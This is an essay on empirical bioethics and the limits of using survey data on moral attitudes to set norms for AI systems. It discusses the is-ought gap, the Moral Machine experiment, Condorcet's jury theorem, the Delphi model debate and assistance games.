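# What empirical bioethics teaches about using survey data to set norms for AI

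## What is empirical bioethics, and why have surveys been proposed as a guide for AI?

Empirical bioethics combines social-science data with ethical argument to reach conclusions about what should be done in medicine and the life sciences. Much of its evidence is attitude data, meaning data on what patients, nurses, doctors or members of the public say they prefer, judge right or find acceptable. Researchers collect it through surveys, interviews and choice tasks, in which people pick between described options. Bioethicists have argued for more than twenty years about how such data can support an ethical conclusion. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question, because some of them survey the public's moral preferences to decide how AI systems should behave.

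The question is hard because surveys yield descriptive claims, about what is the case, while ethics needs normative claims, about what ought to be done. A poll might support the descriptive claim that most people would give a hospital bed to the younger of two patients. A doctor can accept that finding and still reject the normative claim that the hospital should give the younger patient the bed.

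Writers on bioethics define empirical bioethics differently. *Evidence-based ethics?* counts any use of social-science methods to examine a bioethical issue, including a purely descriptive study of whether people in different cultures think that doctors should disclose a life-threatening diagnosis. In *Research across the disciplines*, Mertz, Inthorn and colleagues (2014) use a narrower definition, in which data collection is "a required step towards a normative conclusion". The narrower definition is the relevant one for AI, since a company that surveys the public in order to write rules for a chatbot also wants to reach a normative conclusion.

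### Preferences, moral judgements and considered judgements

*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* points out that researchers on health priorities use "public values", "societal preferences" and "public attitudes" for much the same data. A problem from the COVID-19 pandemic shows why some of these terms should be kept distinct. Two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die.

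A preference is what someone wants or would choose. One patient's sister can want her brother to have the bed while admitting that he has no better claim to it than the stranger beside him. A moral judgement is a view about what is right, fair or permissible, regardless of who benefits. The sister may judge that the bed should go to the patient with the better chance of survival, even if that is the stranger. *Preferences as fairness judgments* gives a similar example from health funding, in which a person can think policy A is better for herself but favour policy B because she thinks it is fairer.

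A considered judgement is a moral judgement that someone makes with the relevant facts, time to reflect and no evident bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls wanted the person judging to be reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and without a personal stake in the result. The sister is frightened and has a great deal at stake. A retired nurse comes much closer to meeting these conditions if the nurse has no relative on the ward, knows what a 25% chance of survival means and has had time to think.

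Surveys can easily confuse preferences with moral judgements. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) asked 306 Australians to imagine themselves as lay members of a hospital committee and decide which of two patients should get a bed. Each respondent made fourteen such choices, based on the patients' age, occupation, caring responsibilities, earlier health and chance of survival. After each choice, respondents also said whether it would have been fairer to allocate the bed at random, such as by tossing a coin. One pair consisted of a 25-year-old health care worker with a small child and a retired 75-year-old who looked after an adult dependant, both with a 50% chance of survival. Of the 44 people who saw this pair, 32 chose the 25-year-old, yet about 23 said that random allocation would have been fairer, so at least eleven people must have done both. A researcher who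 recorded only the choices would have reported clear public support for favouring the younger patient, and would have missed that about half of these respondents thought random allocation fairer.

Researchers can also ask for moral judgements directly. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* reports two British surveys. In the second, 505 people marked each of 30 patient characteristics as counting in a patient's favour, counting against the patient, or not counting at all. This format lets respondents say that a characteristic is irrelevant, which a forced choice between two patients does not.

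Neither format guarantees considered judgements. About a third of the Australian respondents followed no discernible strategy, and as a group they slightly favoured patients with a 5% chance of survival over those with better odds. Street and colleagues thought some of them might have misunderstood the figure.

### How bioethics came to use surveys and interviews

Bioethics took shape in the late 1960s with little help from social science. Dialysis, kidney transplants and artificial respiration were raising questions that traditional medical knowledge did not settle, and in the United States theologians and philosophers led the discussion. *The Birth of the Empirical Turn in Bioethics* (Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx, 2005) gives several reasons why sociologists stayed at the margins. Sociologists wanted to explain how ethical problems arise, whereas ethicists wanted to solve them. A US government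 commission's Belmont Report on human experimentation also gave bioethicists three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) that they could apply to any case without fieldwork. And most ethicists believed that describing how people behave could not establish how they ought to behave.

American bioethics drew criticism early. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who did fieldwork on medical morality in China, accused it of "cultural myopia" because its practitioners assumed that individualism and rational calculation were valid everywhere. Other critics found applying principles too abstract, and of little use to a clinician when two principles conflicted. Borry and colleagues suggest that this dissatisfaction made bioethics more receptive to social science, and that two developments in medicine added to the effect. Doctors and nurses who practised ethics at the bedside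 started to measure how often ethical problems occurred and what ethical policies achieved, and evidence-based medicine raised the standing of data generally. These explanations are hypotheses that Borry and colleagues did not test.

In *Empirical research in bioethical journals. A quantitative analysis* (2006), Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx classified 4,029 articles from nine bioethics journals and found that the empirical share rose from 5.4% in 1990 to 15.4% in 2003. Of the 435 empirical articles, 233 used a one-off descriptive survey and 89 used in-depth interviews. Three journals published 84% of the empirical articles, with *Nursing Ethics* well ahead of the other two, but the increase remained statistically significant without that journal.

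Who answered the questions matters for the comparison with AI. Nurses supplied data for 98 of the articles, patients for 97, physicians for 92 and the general public for only 21. Bioethicists had mostly turned to people with first-hand experience of clinical care, and public opinion polling was a small part of their work.

Growth later slowed. Wangmo, Hauri and colleagues (2018), in *An update on the "empirical turn" in bioethics*, reviewed the same nine journals for 2004 to 2015 and classed 18.1% of 5,567 papers as empirical. The share did not differ significantly between the first six years and the last six. Two journals, *Nursing Ethics* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, published 89.4% of the empirical papers. The *Hastings Center Report*, a founding journal of the field, published three in the twelve years.

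Collecting data is also much easier than using them in an ethical argument. Bioethicists call this second step "integration", and many studies never reach it. In *The use of empirical research in bioethics*, Wangmo and Provoost (2017) surveyed researchers at bioethics institutes in twelve European countries. Of the 200 who completed the questionnaire, 175 had used empirical methods, but only 62 of those (35.4%) had ever tried to combine their findings with normative analysis. A larger share, 59.8%, planned to do so in their current project. Although 78% of all respondents thought empirical research was valuable for normative analysis, only 28.5% agreed that there was a clear method for integration.

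Even 35.4% is probably too high. When Wangmo and Provoost asked researchers how they had integrated data and argument, some named thematic analysis or focus groups, which are ways of handling interview material and include no step from fact to norm. More than half of those invited did not complete the survey, and Wangmo and Provoost suspect that many of these were philosophers who thought it irrelevant to them. Their absence would inflate the proportion of empirical researchers in the sample, though we can infer little from it about how well those researchers integrate data and argument.

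The method that respondents named most often was reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. Suppose a doctor believes that the last bed should go to whoever is likeliest to survive. She then meets two patients whose chances are 50% and 49%, and judges that one percentage point, far smaller than the error in any such forecast, is no reason to let somebody die. So she amends her principle to require a lottery when the chances are similar. *Lottery or Triage?* reports that an expert panel recommended this rule during the pandemic. She can also adjust a judgement to fit her principles. If she feels that an old friend should have the bed, but can find no principle she is willing to defend that would give it to him, she drops the judgement. She reaches equilibrium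 when her principles and considered judgements agree after she has weighed the serious alternatives, though a new case or argument may require further adjustment. Rawls had in mind a person working on her own judgements. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a way to include thousands of strangers' survey answers, using a procedure that tests public attitudes against several ethical theories.

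### The Moral Machine

Savulescu and colleagues developed their procedure around the Moral Machine, the best-known attempt to collect moral preferences for machines. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities opened the website in June 2016 and presented it as a game about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

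Each user saw a drawing of a car whose brakes had failed. One group of characters would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. The question "What should the self-driving car do?" appeared above the drawing, and the user clicked on one of the two outcomes. Each group had one to five characters, taken from a set of twenty that included a baby in a stroller, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

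Each session had thirteen dilemmas. Twelve of them tested six characteristics (sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives), with two dilemmas for each. These twelve also varied at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether its passengers were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random. The design allowed for about 26 million combinations, which let it cover many different situations. But because hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice, the data cannot show whether a user would have given the same answer again.

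To separate the nine factors, the researchers calculated for each one an average marginal component effect. This is a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, with the opposite attribute)

averaged over everything else that varied in the dilemmas. For age the value was 0.49. Since one group or the other had to die, users spared the young roughly three times in four. The table gives all nine preferences in decreasing order of strength, with the differences that Awad and colleagues found when they grouped countries by their answers.

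| Preference, strongest first | Differences between groups of countries |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | Strongest in the Western cluster |
| Young over old | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking pedestrians | About the same everywhere |
| Higher over lower social status | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
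| Fit over overweight | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | About the same everywhere |
| Staying on course over swerving | Varies |

A statistical procedure grouped 130 countries, each with at least 100 respondents, by the similarity of their nine scores. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin American countries, together with France and some territories once under French leadership. The clusters differ mostly in how much weight people gave to a preference, and seldom in its direction.

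Readers can misread the country scores on the project's public website, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Japan at 0.00 for sparing more lives. Japanese users had the weakest such preference among the 117 countries on the scale, but they were not indifferent to the number of deaths.

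Participants selected themselves by finding the website, often through friends who had shared their results, and deciding to play. Most users who gave their details were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% were women. To test whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on sex, age, income and education. Every preference kept its direction and rank, except the small effect for pedestrians and passengers. They also found that countries culturally close to the United States gave similar answers to it (a rank correlation of 0.49). These checks make it unlikely that the surplus of young men produced the main results in the American data, but they cannot correct for other differences between people who choose to play and people who do not.

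Another difficulty is that it is unclear what the clicks recorded. Awad and colleagues say that users clicked on the outcome "that they find preferable", but the on-screen question was what the car *should* do. Some users presumably gave a moral judgement and others a preference, and we cannot tell which from a click. It is even harder to call the clicks considered judgements. The closest the design came to inviting reflection was after each session, when users could edit a summary of their decisions to indicate how much each factor mattered to them. The paper does not analyse those edits.

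The researchers mostly made a modest claim for their data. They argued that carmakers and regulators need to know what the public expects, because people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to share the road with them, if they find the cars' ethics repugnant. The paper compares its results with the rules that a German government commission issued in 2017. The commission prohibited any distinction by age, but Moral Machine users strongly favoured the young. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong. They add that their sample is no "final word on societal preferences". In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the team describe the role of such data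 as "modest yet valuable", a supplement to what policymakers already know about their constituents.

Yet the paper also goes further. It calls the three strongest preferences possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, and it ends with the prospect of a community deciding what is right and then making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Knowing what the public will tolerate is useful to a regulator who has already worked out what is right. But defining what is right by the public's preferences requires a separate argument, which a large sample does not supply.

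### Three uses of surveys for AI

Developers can use surveys of moral attitudes to choose a rule, supply training data, or check an existing document. The survey answers carry much more weight in some of these uses than in others.

When a developer or regulator uses a survey to choose a rule, the answers help settle an open question, such as whether a self-driving car should take age into account. If the regulator permits this because most respondents favoured the young, the justification rests largely on the survey result, and any fault in the sample or the question affects the rule. Critics can at least read the rule, ask for the reasoning and compare it with the German commission's.

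Using survey answers as training data is less open, because nobody has to write down a rule and defend it. Engineers fit a statistical model to people's answers, the model predicts what those people would choose in new cases, and the system acts on the predictions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises a voting algorithm of this kind, which researchers built for self-driving cars from Moral Machine data. Moral Machine users were somewhat more willing to save executives than homeless people, and a model that fits their choices well will reproduce that tendency unless an engineer notices and removes it. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has combined training with the choice of rules by training a model on principles that members of the public had voted for.

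Checking a document is the use that relies least on survey data. Drafters have already written a policy on other grounds, and they use a survey to find the passages that people reject. OpenAI has done this with its Model Spec, the published document stating how its models should behave. When people disagree with a passage, the drafters have a reason to reconsider it, but they can keep it if their reasons hold up. They also decide which disagreements count, so they can make the check as demanding or undemanding as they like.

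Researchers have extended checking from documents to the behaviour of finished systems. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tests language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the nine Moral Machine factors. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* adapts three of the factors (number of people, age and social status) to non-fatal dilemmas for robots that run on language models, and compares the results with national scores from the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. This comparison is harmless as description, but an auditor who counts agreement with the national score as a pass has chosen a rule without arguing for it. Under that rule, a robot in Mexico that favours people of higher status will do better than one that ignores status.

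## Can a survey result by itself show what ought to be done?

An auditor who fails a robot for departing from the national average has reasoned from what people think to what a machine ought to do. Bioethicists know this step well from medicine. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of adults think a hospital may give its last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients, and a newspaper concludes that hospitals ought to be allowed to do so. Written out, the argument runs:

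1. In a survey, 70% of respondents judged the practice acceptable.
2. The respondents are representative of adults in the country.
3. So most adults in the country judge the practice acceptable.
4. So hospitals ought to be allowed to follow the practice.

We can infer line 3 from lines 1 and 2 using statistics. But line 4 is a normative claim, and line 3 alone cannot establish it. The argument also needs a bridging premise, which is a normative claim that connects the survey result to the conclusion. The simplest candidate is "if most adults judge a practice acceptable, hospitals ought to be allowed to follow it". The argument is valid with that premise, so the dispute is then about whether the premise is true. A bigger survey wouldn't settle that dispute, because even forty million respondents would only make us more confident of line 3.

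Published studies often leave the bridging premise out. Salloch, Schildmann and Vollmann (2012), in *Empirical research in medical ethics*, call such work "cryptonormative" because it relies on a normative claim without stating it. Their example is a survey of French hospital nurses, 48% of whom supported legalising euthanasia and 29% physician-assisted suicide. Nurses with training in palliative care were less likely to support legalising assisted suicide. The researchers recommended better knowledge of palliative care, partly because it could help to clarify the euthanasia debate. Salloch and colleagues reply that if training lowers support for legalisation, a reader can take the recommendation as a stand against legalisation, a position the researchers never argued for. One could instead defend the recommendation by arguing that dying patients deserve skilled care, but that is also a normative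 premise, and the nurses' answers don't establish it.

### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

The "is-ought fallacy" and the "naturalistic fallacy" are different mistakes, but critics who accuse empirical bioethics of them often treat them as the same.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. On the usual reading, this is-ought gap means that no set of purely factual premises entails a normative conclusion. The newspaper's argument has this gap between lines 3 and 4.

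The naturalistic fallacy, which G. E. Moore named in *Principia Ethica* (1903), is the mistake of defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant. Moore tested such definitions by asking whether a question remains open. "Most people approve of this, but is it acceptable?" is a sensible question, whereas "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is not. So "acceptable" doesn't mean "approved by most people", and the newspaper can't be defended by saying that it does and that line 3 therefore already contains the moral conclusion.

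Moore's open-question test can show that two terms differ in meaning, but terms with different meanings can still refer to the same thing. For example, it was once an open question whether water is H₂O, and it is. A defender of majority opinion could therefore claim, as a discovery about ethics, that being right and being widely approved are the same property. She would still need an argument for this claim, because the test rules out establishing it from the meanings of the words alone.

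De Vries and Gordijn (2009), in *Empirical Ethics and Its Alleged Meta-Ethical Fallacies*, discuss both charges and a third, that empirical ethics violates the distinction between facts and values. They reply that empirical ethics need not commit any of these errors. A researcher who states her normative premise openly has not derived an "ought" from an "is". If she treats "most nurses approve" as information about nurses, she has not defined "right" as "approved", and she can report the nurses' values as facts about them without endorsing those values. The charges therefore apply to particular studies, not to the field as a whole. But a researcher who states her normative premise openly still has to defend it.

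Some bioethicists reject the division of labour behind this reply. *How Experience Confronts Ethics* (2009) objects that a strict divide lets facts inform how norms are applied but never challenge the norms themselves. Experience sometimes leads people to abandon a norm. A doctor who believes in telling patients everything at once may change her mind after seeing some of them suffer from it. But she does so because she already thinks their suffering counts against the practice, so she can learn a great deal from her patients without contradicting Hume's point.

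Bioethics researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to draw normative recommendations from empirical work. Of the 25 researchers in *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics*, 16 accepted this and nine rejected it, though all accepted that empirical work may aim to describe the context of a practice and to identify ethical issues in it.

### Further reasons against relying on data alone

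Even someone unpersuaded by Hume has reasons not to let data alone settle an ethical question. One theoretical reason, from Salloch and colleagues, is that the facts we need depend on the ethical theory we hold. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, will need different facts about the last hospital bed from a follower of Kant, who puts the duties owed to each patient first. A researcher who collects attitudes without an ethical theory in mind will find out only by luck whether those attitudes matter.

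There are also methodological reasons not to rely on a survey result alone. According to *How stable are moral judgements*, a study of Norwegian doctors, the attitudes people express can be shaped by the survey's design and by current news coverage. Moral questions may be especially open to these effects, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides and few people hold a settled view. A survey answer also doesn't show how the person reached it. *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, a review of policy on research with human tissue, warns that a stated opinion may express intense moral reflection, or may come from misunderstanding, selfishness or self-deception. It concludes that public opinion alone should not dictate policy.

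In practice, people's opinions often can't be turned into a clear policy. Salloch and colleagues describe a survey of 1,052 physicians in Vermont. The physicians were polarised over legalising assisted suicide, and about half were willing to take part if it became legal. A legislator who had resolved to follow the data would still have to look beyond this survey to decide how to act on an even split, and whether to ask physicians, patients or voters in the first place.

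### Does majority opinion make an act right?

The strongest bridging premise is that majority opinion makes an act right. Gustavsson and Lindblom, in *It seems important to study public values regarding priority setting principles*, test it with an invented case. Suppose that most people in a country believe that hospitals should deny intensive care to patients with red hair. If majority opinion makes an act right, then hospitals there ought to deny these patients intensive care. Hardly anyone will accept this conclusion, and since the argument is valid, we have to reject the premise.

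A defender could restrict the premise to majorities without prejudice. This would protect the red-haired patients, but to decide whether a majority is prejudiced, we need a standard of fair treatment that doesn't come from the majority's opinion. We could apply that standard directly to the hospital's rule and have our answer without a survey.

She could also weaken the premise and say that majority opinion always carries some weight, though other considerations can outweigh it. Gustavsson and Lindblom resist this too. If it were true, a majority's wish to refuse care to a red-haired patient would be a reason to refuse it, even if an outweighed one, and most of us would say it is no reason at all.

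If majority opinion determined what is right, an early abolitionist in a society where most people accepted slavery would have been mistaken by definition, and would have become correct once most people opposed it. But abolitionists thought the majority was wrong, not that their own claim was false until enough people agreed with it.

A democratic government may still have good reason to heed its citizens. That reason concerns who should decide, though, and a legitimate decision can still be a bad one. Gustavsson and Lindblom themselves think it would be strange if public values had no bearing on how a democracy distributes health care.

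### Is wide agreement evidence of the truth?

Someone who denies that majority support makes an act right can still think it is evidence that the act is right, much as agreement among many witnesses is evidence about a robbery. Pär Segerdahl finds this idea absurd, writing on The Ethics Blog that it would be "a joke" to treat public support for euthanasia as evidence that euthanasia is probably right, with more studies needed before we can be sure.

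The idea deserves a better hearing than that, because the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem in 1785 that seems to support it. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each of *n* people, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer, and they choose independently of each other. The probability that the majority is correct is then

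P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, P approaches certainty as the group grows.

If 1,001 respondents each independently have a 55% chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right is about 99.9%. On average, about 551 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a result in which fewer than 501 are right lies more than three standard deviations below the average.

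If each respondent is instead right 45% of the time, the majority in a large survey is almost certain to be wrong. The same calculation, with the two answers exchanged, puts its chance of being right below 0.1%, or roughly one in 1,300 surveys.

A researcher sees only the answers. Suppose that 551 people say a practice is acceptable and 450 say it is not. We would expect this split if the practice is acceptable and respondents are right 55% of the time. We would expect exactly the same split if the practice is wrong and they are right 45% of the time. The rule for updating on evidence makes the point precisely. If *a* people call the practice acceptable and *b* people do not, we should multiply our earlier odds that it is acceptable by

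(p / (1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If each respondent independently has a probability *p* of 0.55 of judging the practice correctly, and one answer leads by 101 responses, the survey multiplies the odds that this answer is right by more than 600 million. If *p* is 0.45, it divides the odds by the same number. Someone who thinks the two values of *p* equally likely has learned nothing about the practice from the survey, and surveying a million more people would not change that.

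The theorem therefore depends on respondents' competence, which the survey cannot establish. We can measure a weather forecaster's competence because we find out the next day whether it rained. To measure moral competence the same way, a researcher would need a list of correct moral answers, and she would not need a survey for the questions on that list. She could test respondents on easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but a perfect score would be weak evidence that they can judge who should get the last bed. Competence probably also varies from question to question. People who are sensible about most of medicine could share a prejudice about red hair, and on that subject their *p* would fall below one half.

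The respondents' independence is just as doubtful, because people get their moral views from the same churches, schools and newspapers. If the 1,001 respondents took their opinions from eleven newspapers with 91 readers each, the survey would have only eleven independent voters. If each newspaper were right 55% of the time, the probability that the majority is right would drop from 99.9% to about 63%.

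So Segerdahl's joke is a slight exaggeration. A survey could be evidence of what is right if we had separate reasons to trust the respondents on that question, such as their knowing the facts and having no stake in the outcome. But we can't get those reasons, or the judgement that they are good enough, from the survey result itself.

### The dispute over Delphi

AI researchers have argued over the same points about Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million examples built from the judgements of crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Delphi outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang and colleagues presented the system as descriptive ethics, which records what people believe and makes no claim about moral truth.

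Talat, Blix and colleagues replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objecting to building any model that passes moral judgement. They developed the case in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that someone who wants to describe a population's morals can survey it and report the results, but that a system that generates verdicts on any situation a user types in is normative, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues called their data a "moral textbook" for machines, and object that "descriptive models do not require textbooks, and do not make decisions."

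In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey's staff report dominant opinions without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should abide by those opinions would require further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not offer.

The concession that a bridging premise is missing is correct, but the description of Delphi is less convincing. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between descriptive and prescriptive ethics by contrasting "people think abandoning babies is bad" with "abandoning babies is bad", and Delphi's outputs have the second form. The World Values Survey publishes percentages for named countries. A model that printed "most of our American annotators would call this rude" would fit the comparison much better.

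The revised paper also revives the idea that agreement is evidence. Averaging many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar can give a better estimate than one person's guess. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a moral realist, who believes moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, could see averaging moral judgements the same way, though they don't commit to this view. Talat and colleagues had a similar case in mind, a contest in which the average guess at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. They call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, since an ox has a weight we can check.

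A realist will answer that this assumes what it needs to prove, because she thinks moral questions have correct answers. Another of Talat and colleagues' examples is harder for her to dismiss. In some parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma. A realist who thinks this hostility is wrong must admit that averaging more local opinions would only measure a prejudice more precisely. She can't use a survey to find moral facts until she knows which groups are competent to perceive them.

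The Delphi team did not leave everything to the crowd either. For the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them. The team counted every contradiction as bias and reduced the rate to 0.7% by training a new version on extra judgements from crowdworkers. This was sensible, and it was also a normative decision. The team chose which questions the crowdworkers answered, many of which were about race, gender and other social identities, and used the declaration to measure whether the new version was less biased. It would have had no reason to do either if it had regarded the crowd's original judgements as the final standard.

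In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues make narrower claims. They present Delphi as a predictor of the judgements of US participants, who were mainly educated and white, and say that it isn't ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on new examples, which measures its agreement with them, not its moral accuracy. But Jiang and colleagues also use Delphi to steer another model, by having it pick the most morally positive sentences for a computer-written story. Using predictions this way assumes that a system ought to do what these respondents would approve of. That assumption is nearly harmless in a short story, but in a program that advises hospitals it would need the defence that Jiang and colleagues say they have not given.

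### Does a utility function close the gap?

Some AI researchers instead start by explicitly assuming a normative framework. In an "assistance game", they assume that the person a machine serves has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the person values it. The machine estimates this function from what the person does and says, and acts to make the number as high as possible. The data only fill in the framework's details, so the researchers don't derive an "ought" from data alone.

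Spizzirri (2026) replies in *The Specification Trap* that this only "relocates the is-ought gap". Spizzirri argues that designers who represent human values as a utility function have already taken a normative position, even if the decision looks purely technical. A utility function also ranks every outcome on a single scale, so it misrepresents human values if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

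Spizzirri is right that the gap has moved. No amount of data about a person's choices can show that a machine ought to maximise the function that best fits them. But the assumption also includes the claim that the person's choices fit a utility function, which is partly a factual matter. An experiment could reveal that someone consistently picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and no utility function represents those choices. The normative part is the bridging premise that the machine ought to act on the function.

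Moving the gap is also not a mistake in itself. Hume's point is that a normative conclusion needs a normative premise, and any argument with such a premise has "relocated" the gap in Spizzirri's sense. A nurse who believes she should respect her patient's wishes, and asks him what they are, reasons this way without committing a fallacy. The objection shows that designers of assistance games need to defend their premise, but they may still be able to do so.

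Spizzirri relies here on Berlin, whose view is influential but disputed. Engineers can also accommodate part of that view by letting a system treat some options as incomparable. Spizzirri answers that the system must still pick one, and that if it picks arbitrarily, it can no longer be called aligned with human values. The second point seems hasty. About half of the Australians who had to choose between the young health care worker and the retired carer thought random allocation would have been fairer. If neither patient has the better claim, tossing a coin may fit our values best.

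Spizzirri's reply to moral realists is stronger. Even if there are objective moral facts and people's choices can in principle track them, we would still need to know whether a given model reflected those facts or only the biases of the people who supplied the data. This is the jury theorem's problem of competence, and it applies to a utility function as much as to a poll.

The same demand applies to Spizzirri's own proposal to build systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people. Spizzirri grants that new data do not justify a norm merely by being more recent. But a machine could acquire bad values through years of interaction with people, as could a child who grows up among people who despise Roma. The claim that a machine ought to act on values developed this way is another bridging premise that needs an argument.

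## What work can attitude data do in a moral argument?

A survey can help someone who already has a bridging premise, but it can't supply the premise. A nurse who believes she should respect her patient's wishes still has to find out what they are. Salloch and colleagues deny that attitudes alone can settle an ethical question, but they say researchers can use attitude data to supply the facts that an ethical theory requires, detect new moral problems, and help people put a norm into practice.

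The amount and kind of data an argument needs depend on the theory behind it. *The normative background of empirical-ethical research* (Salloch, Wäscher and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a preference utilitarian with a virtue theorist. A preference utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. To choose a rule for the last intensive-care bed, she would want a large survey of what people prefer and how strongly, and she could put the answers into her calculation. A virtue theorist asks what a person of good character would do. He might learn more from a dozen long interviews with doctors who have had to turn a patient away, and he would use them to understand the situation rather than to calculate an answer. Someone who believes that two patients who need the bed have an equal right to it, whatever other people want, may need no attitude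 data to defend a lottery.

Researchers often can't tell which theory suits a problem until they have studied it. For a project on treatment decisions at a German cancer department, Salloch and colleagues listed candidate theories, began observing and interviewing, and chose from the list once they had seen what mattered there. They found that patients' ability to exercise their autonomy depended heavily on how the department organised its decisions, so they picked the philosopher Onora O'Neill's account of autonomy, which stresses institutions. But researchers who choose a theory late can choose one that makes whatever they found acceptable. Salloch and colleagues therefore want the theory to be justified independently of the project. They warn that researchers who rely only on the moral beliefs already present in a practice may perpetuate its wrongs.

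Attitude data can also reveal a moral problem that nobody had noticed. Suppose interviews show that patients get intensive-care beds sooner when their relatives complain. To call this an ethical problem rather than a fault in the booking system, we have to assume that access to a bed shouldn't depend on having pushy relatives. As Salloch and colleagues point out, exploratory research always needs an assumption like this.

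The idea of helping norms work in practice comes from the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who divides applied ethics into four tasks. Ethicists clarify the moral concepts and arguments people use, criticise them, construct norms for the situation, and work out how those norms can take effect. Birnbacher calls the last task "moral pragmatics". Attitudes matter to it even when they have no bearing on whether a norm is right. If a hospital has good reasons to hold a lottery between patients with similar chances, and a survey finds that most people think lotteries callous, the hospital knows it needs to explain the rule well before an emergency. According to *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, neglecting public opinion has had harsh consequences in research on human tissue, including the destruction of millions of blood samples from newborn babies.

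### One finding in eight roles

In *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, Gustavsson and Lindblom give a more detailed account based on reflective equilibrium, which they divide into four steps. A person filters her judgements, formulates principles that account for them, revises each in light of the other, and then seeks agreement with the rest of society. At each step, researchers can study either what people judge or how they reach their judgements, so empirical work has eight possible roles.

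| Step | Content of the judgements | Process behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering judgements | Identify considered judgements | Find out whether, how and with what they vary |
| Formulating principles | Identify principles | Find out how people respond to principles |
| Working back and forth | Find out how people evaluate judgements and principles | Identify methods, alternatives and mistakes of reasoning |
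| Moving from individual to society | Identify socially acceptable principles | Identify the preconditions for agreement |

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of respondents would give the last bed to the younger of two patients. That figure probably mixes considered judgements with hasty ones. Gustavsson and Lindblom note that the researchers who surveyed the British public about ventilator triage did not try to separate the two. A researcher could do so by explaining the patients' chances to respondents and letting them hear arguments on both sides before they answer. If support then drops to 55%, she should use the lower figure in her argument.

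The researcher can also examine what the answers vary with. If respondents under 40 strongly favour the younger patient and those over 70 do not, self-interest may explain part of the result. Gustavsson and Lindblom draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who studied Britain's abolition of slavery and argued that people find it very hard to avoid bias when they reason without input from other social groups. The researcher should therefore include old people in the sample and tell young respondents what an older patient stands to lose.

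The next step is to find a principle that explains the judgements. People might favour the young because they have more years to gain, or because everyone deserves a chance to reach old age. A researcher can separate these explanations with a case where they conflict. Suppose the younger patient is 25 but has an illness that will kill her within two years, and the older is 60 and otherwise healthy. Saving the most years favours the 60-year-old, while giving everyone a chance at a full life favours the 25-year-old, who has had far less of one.

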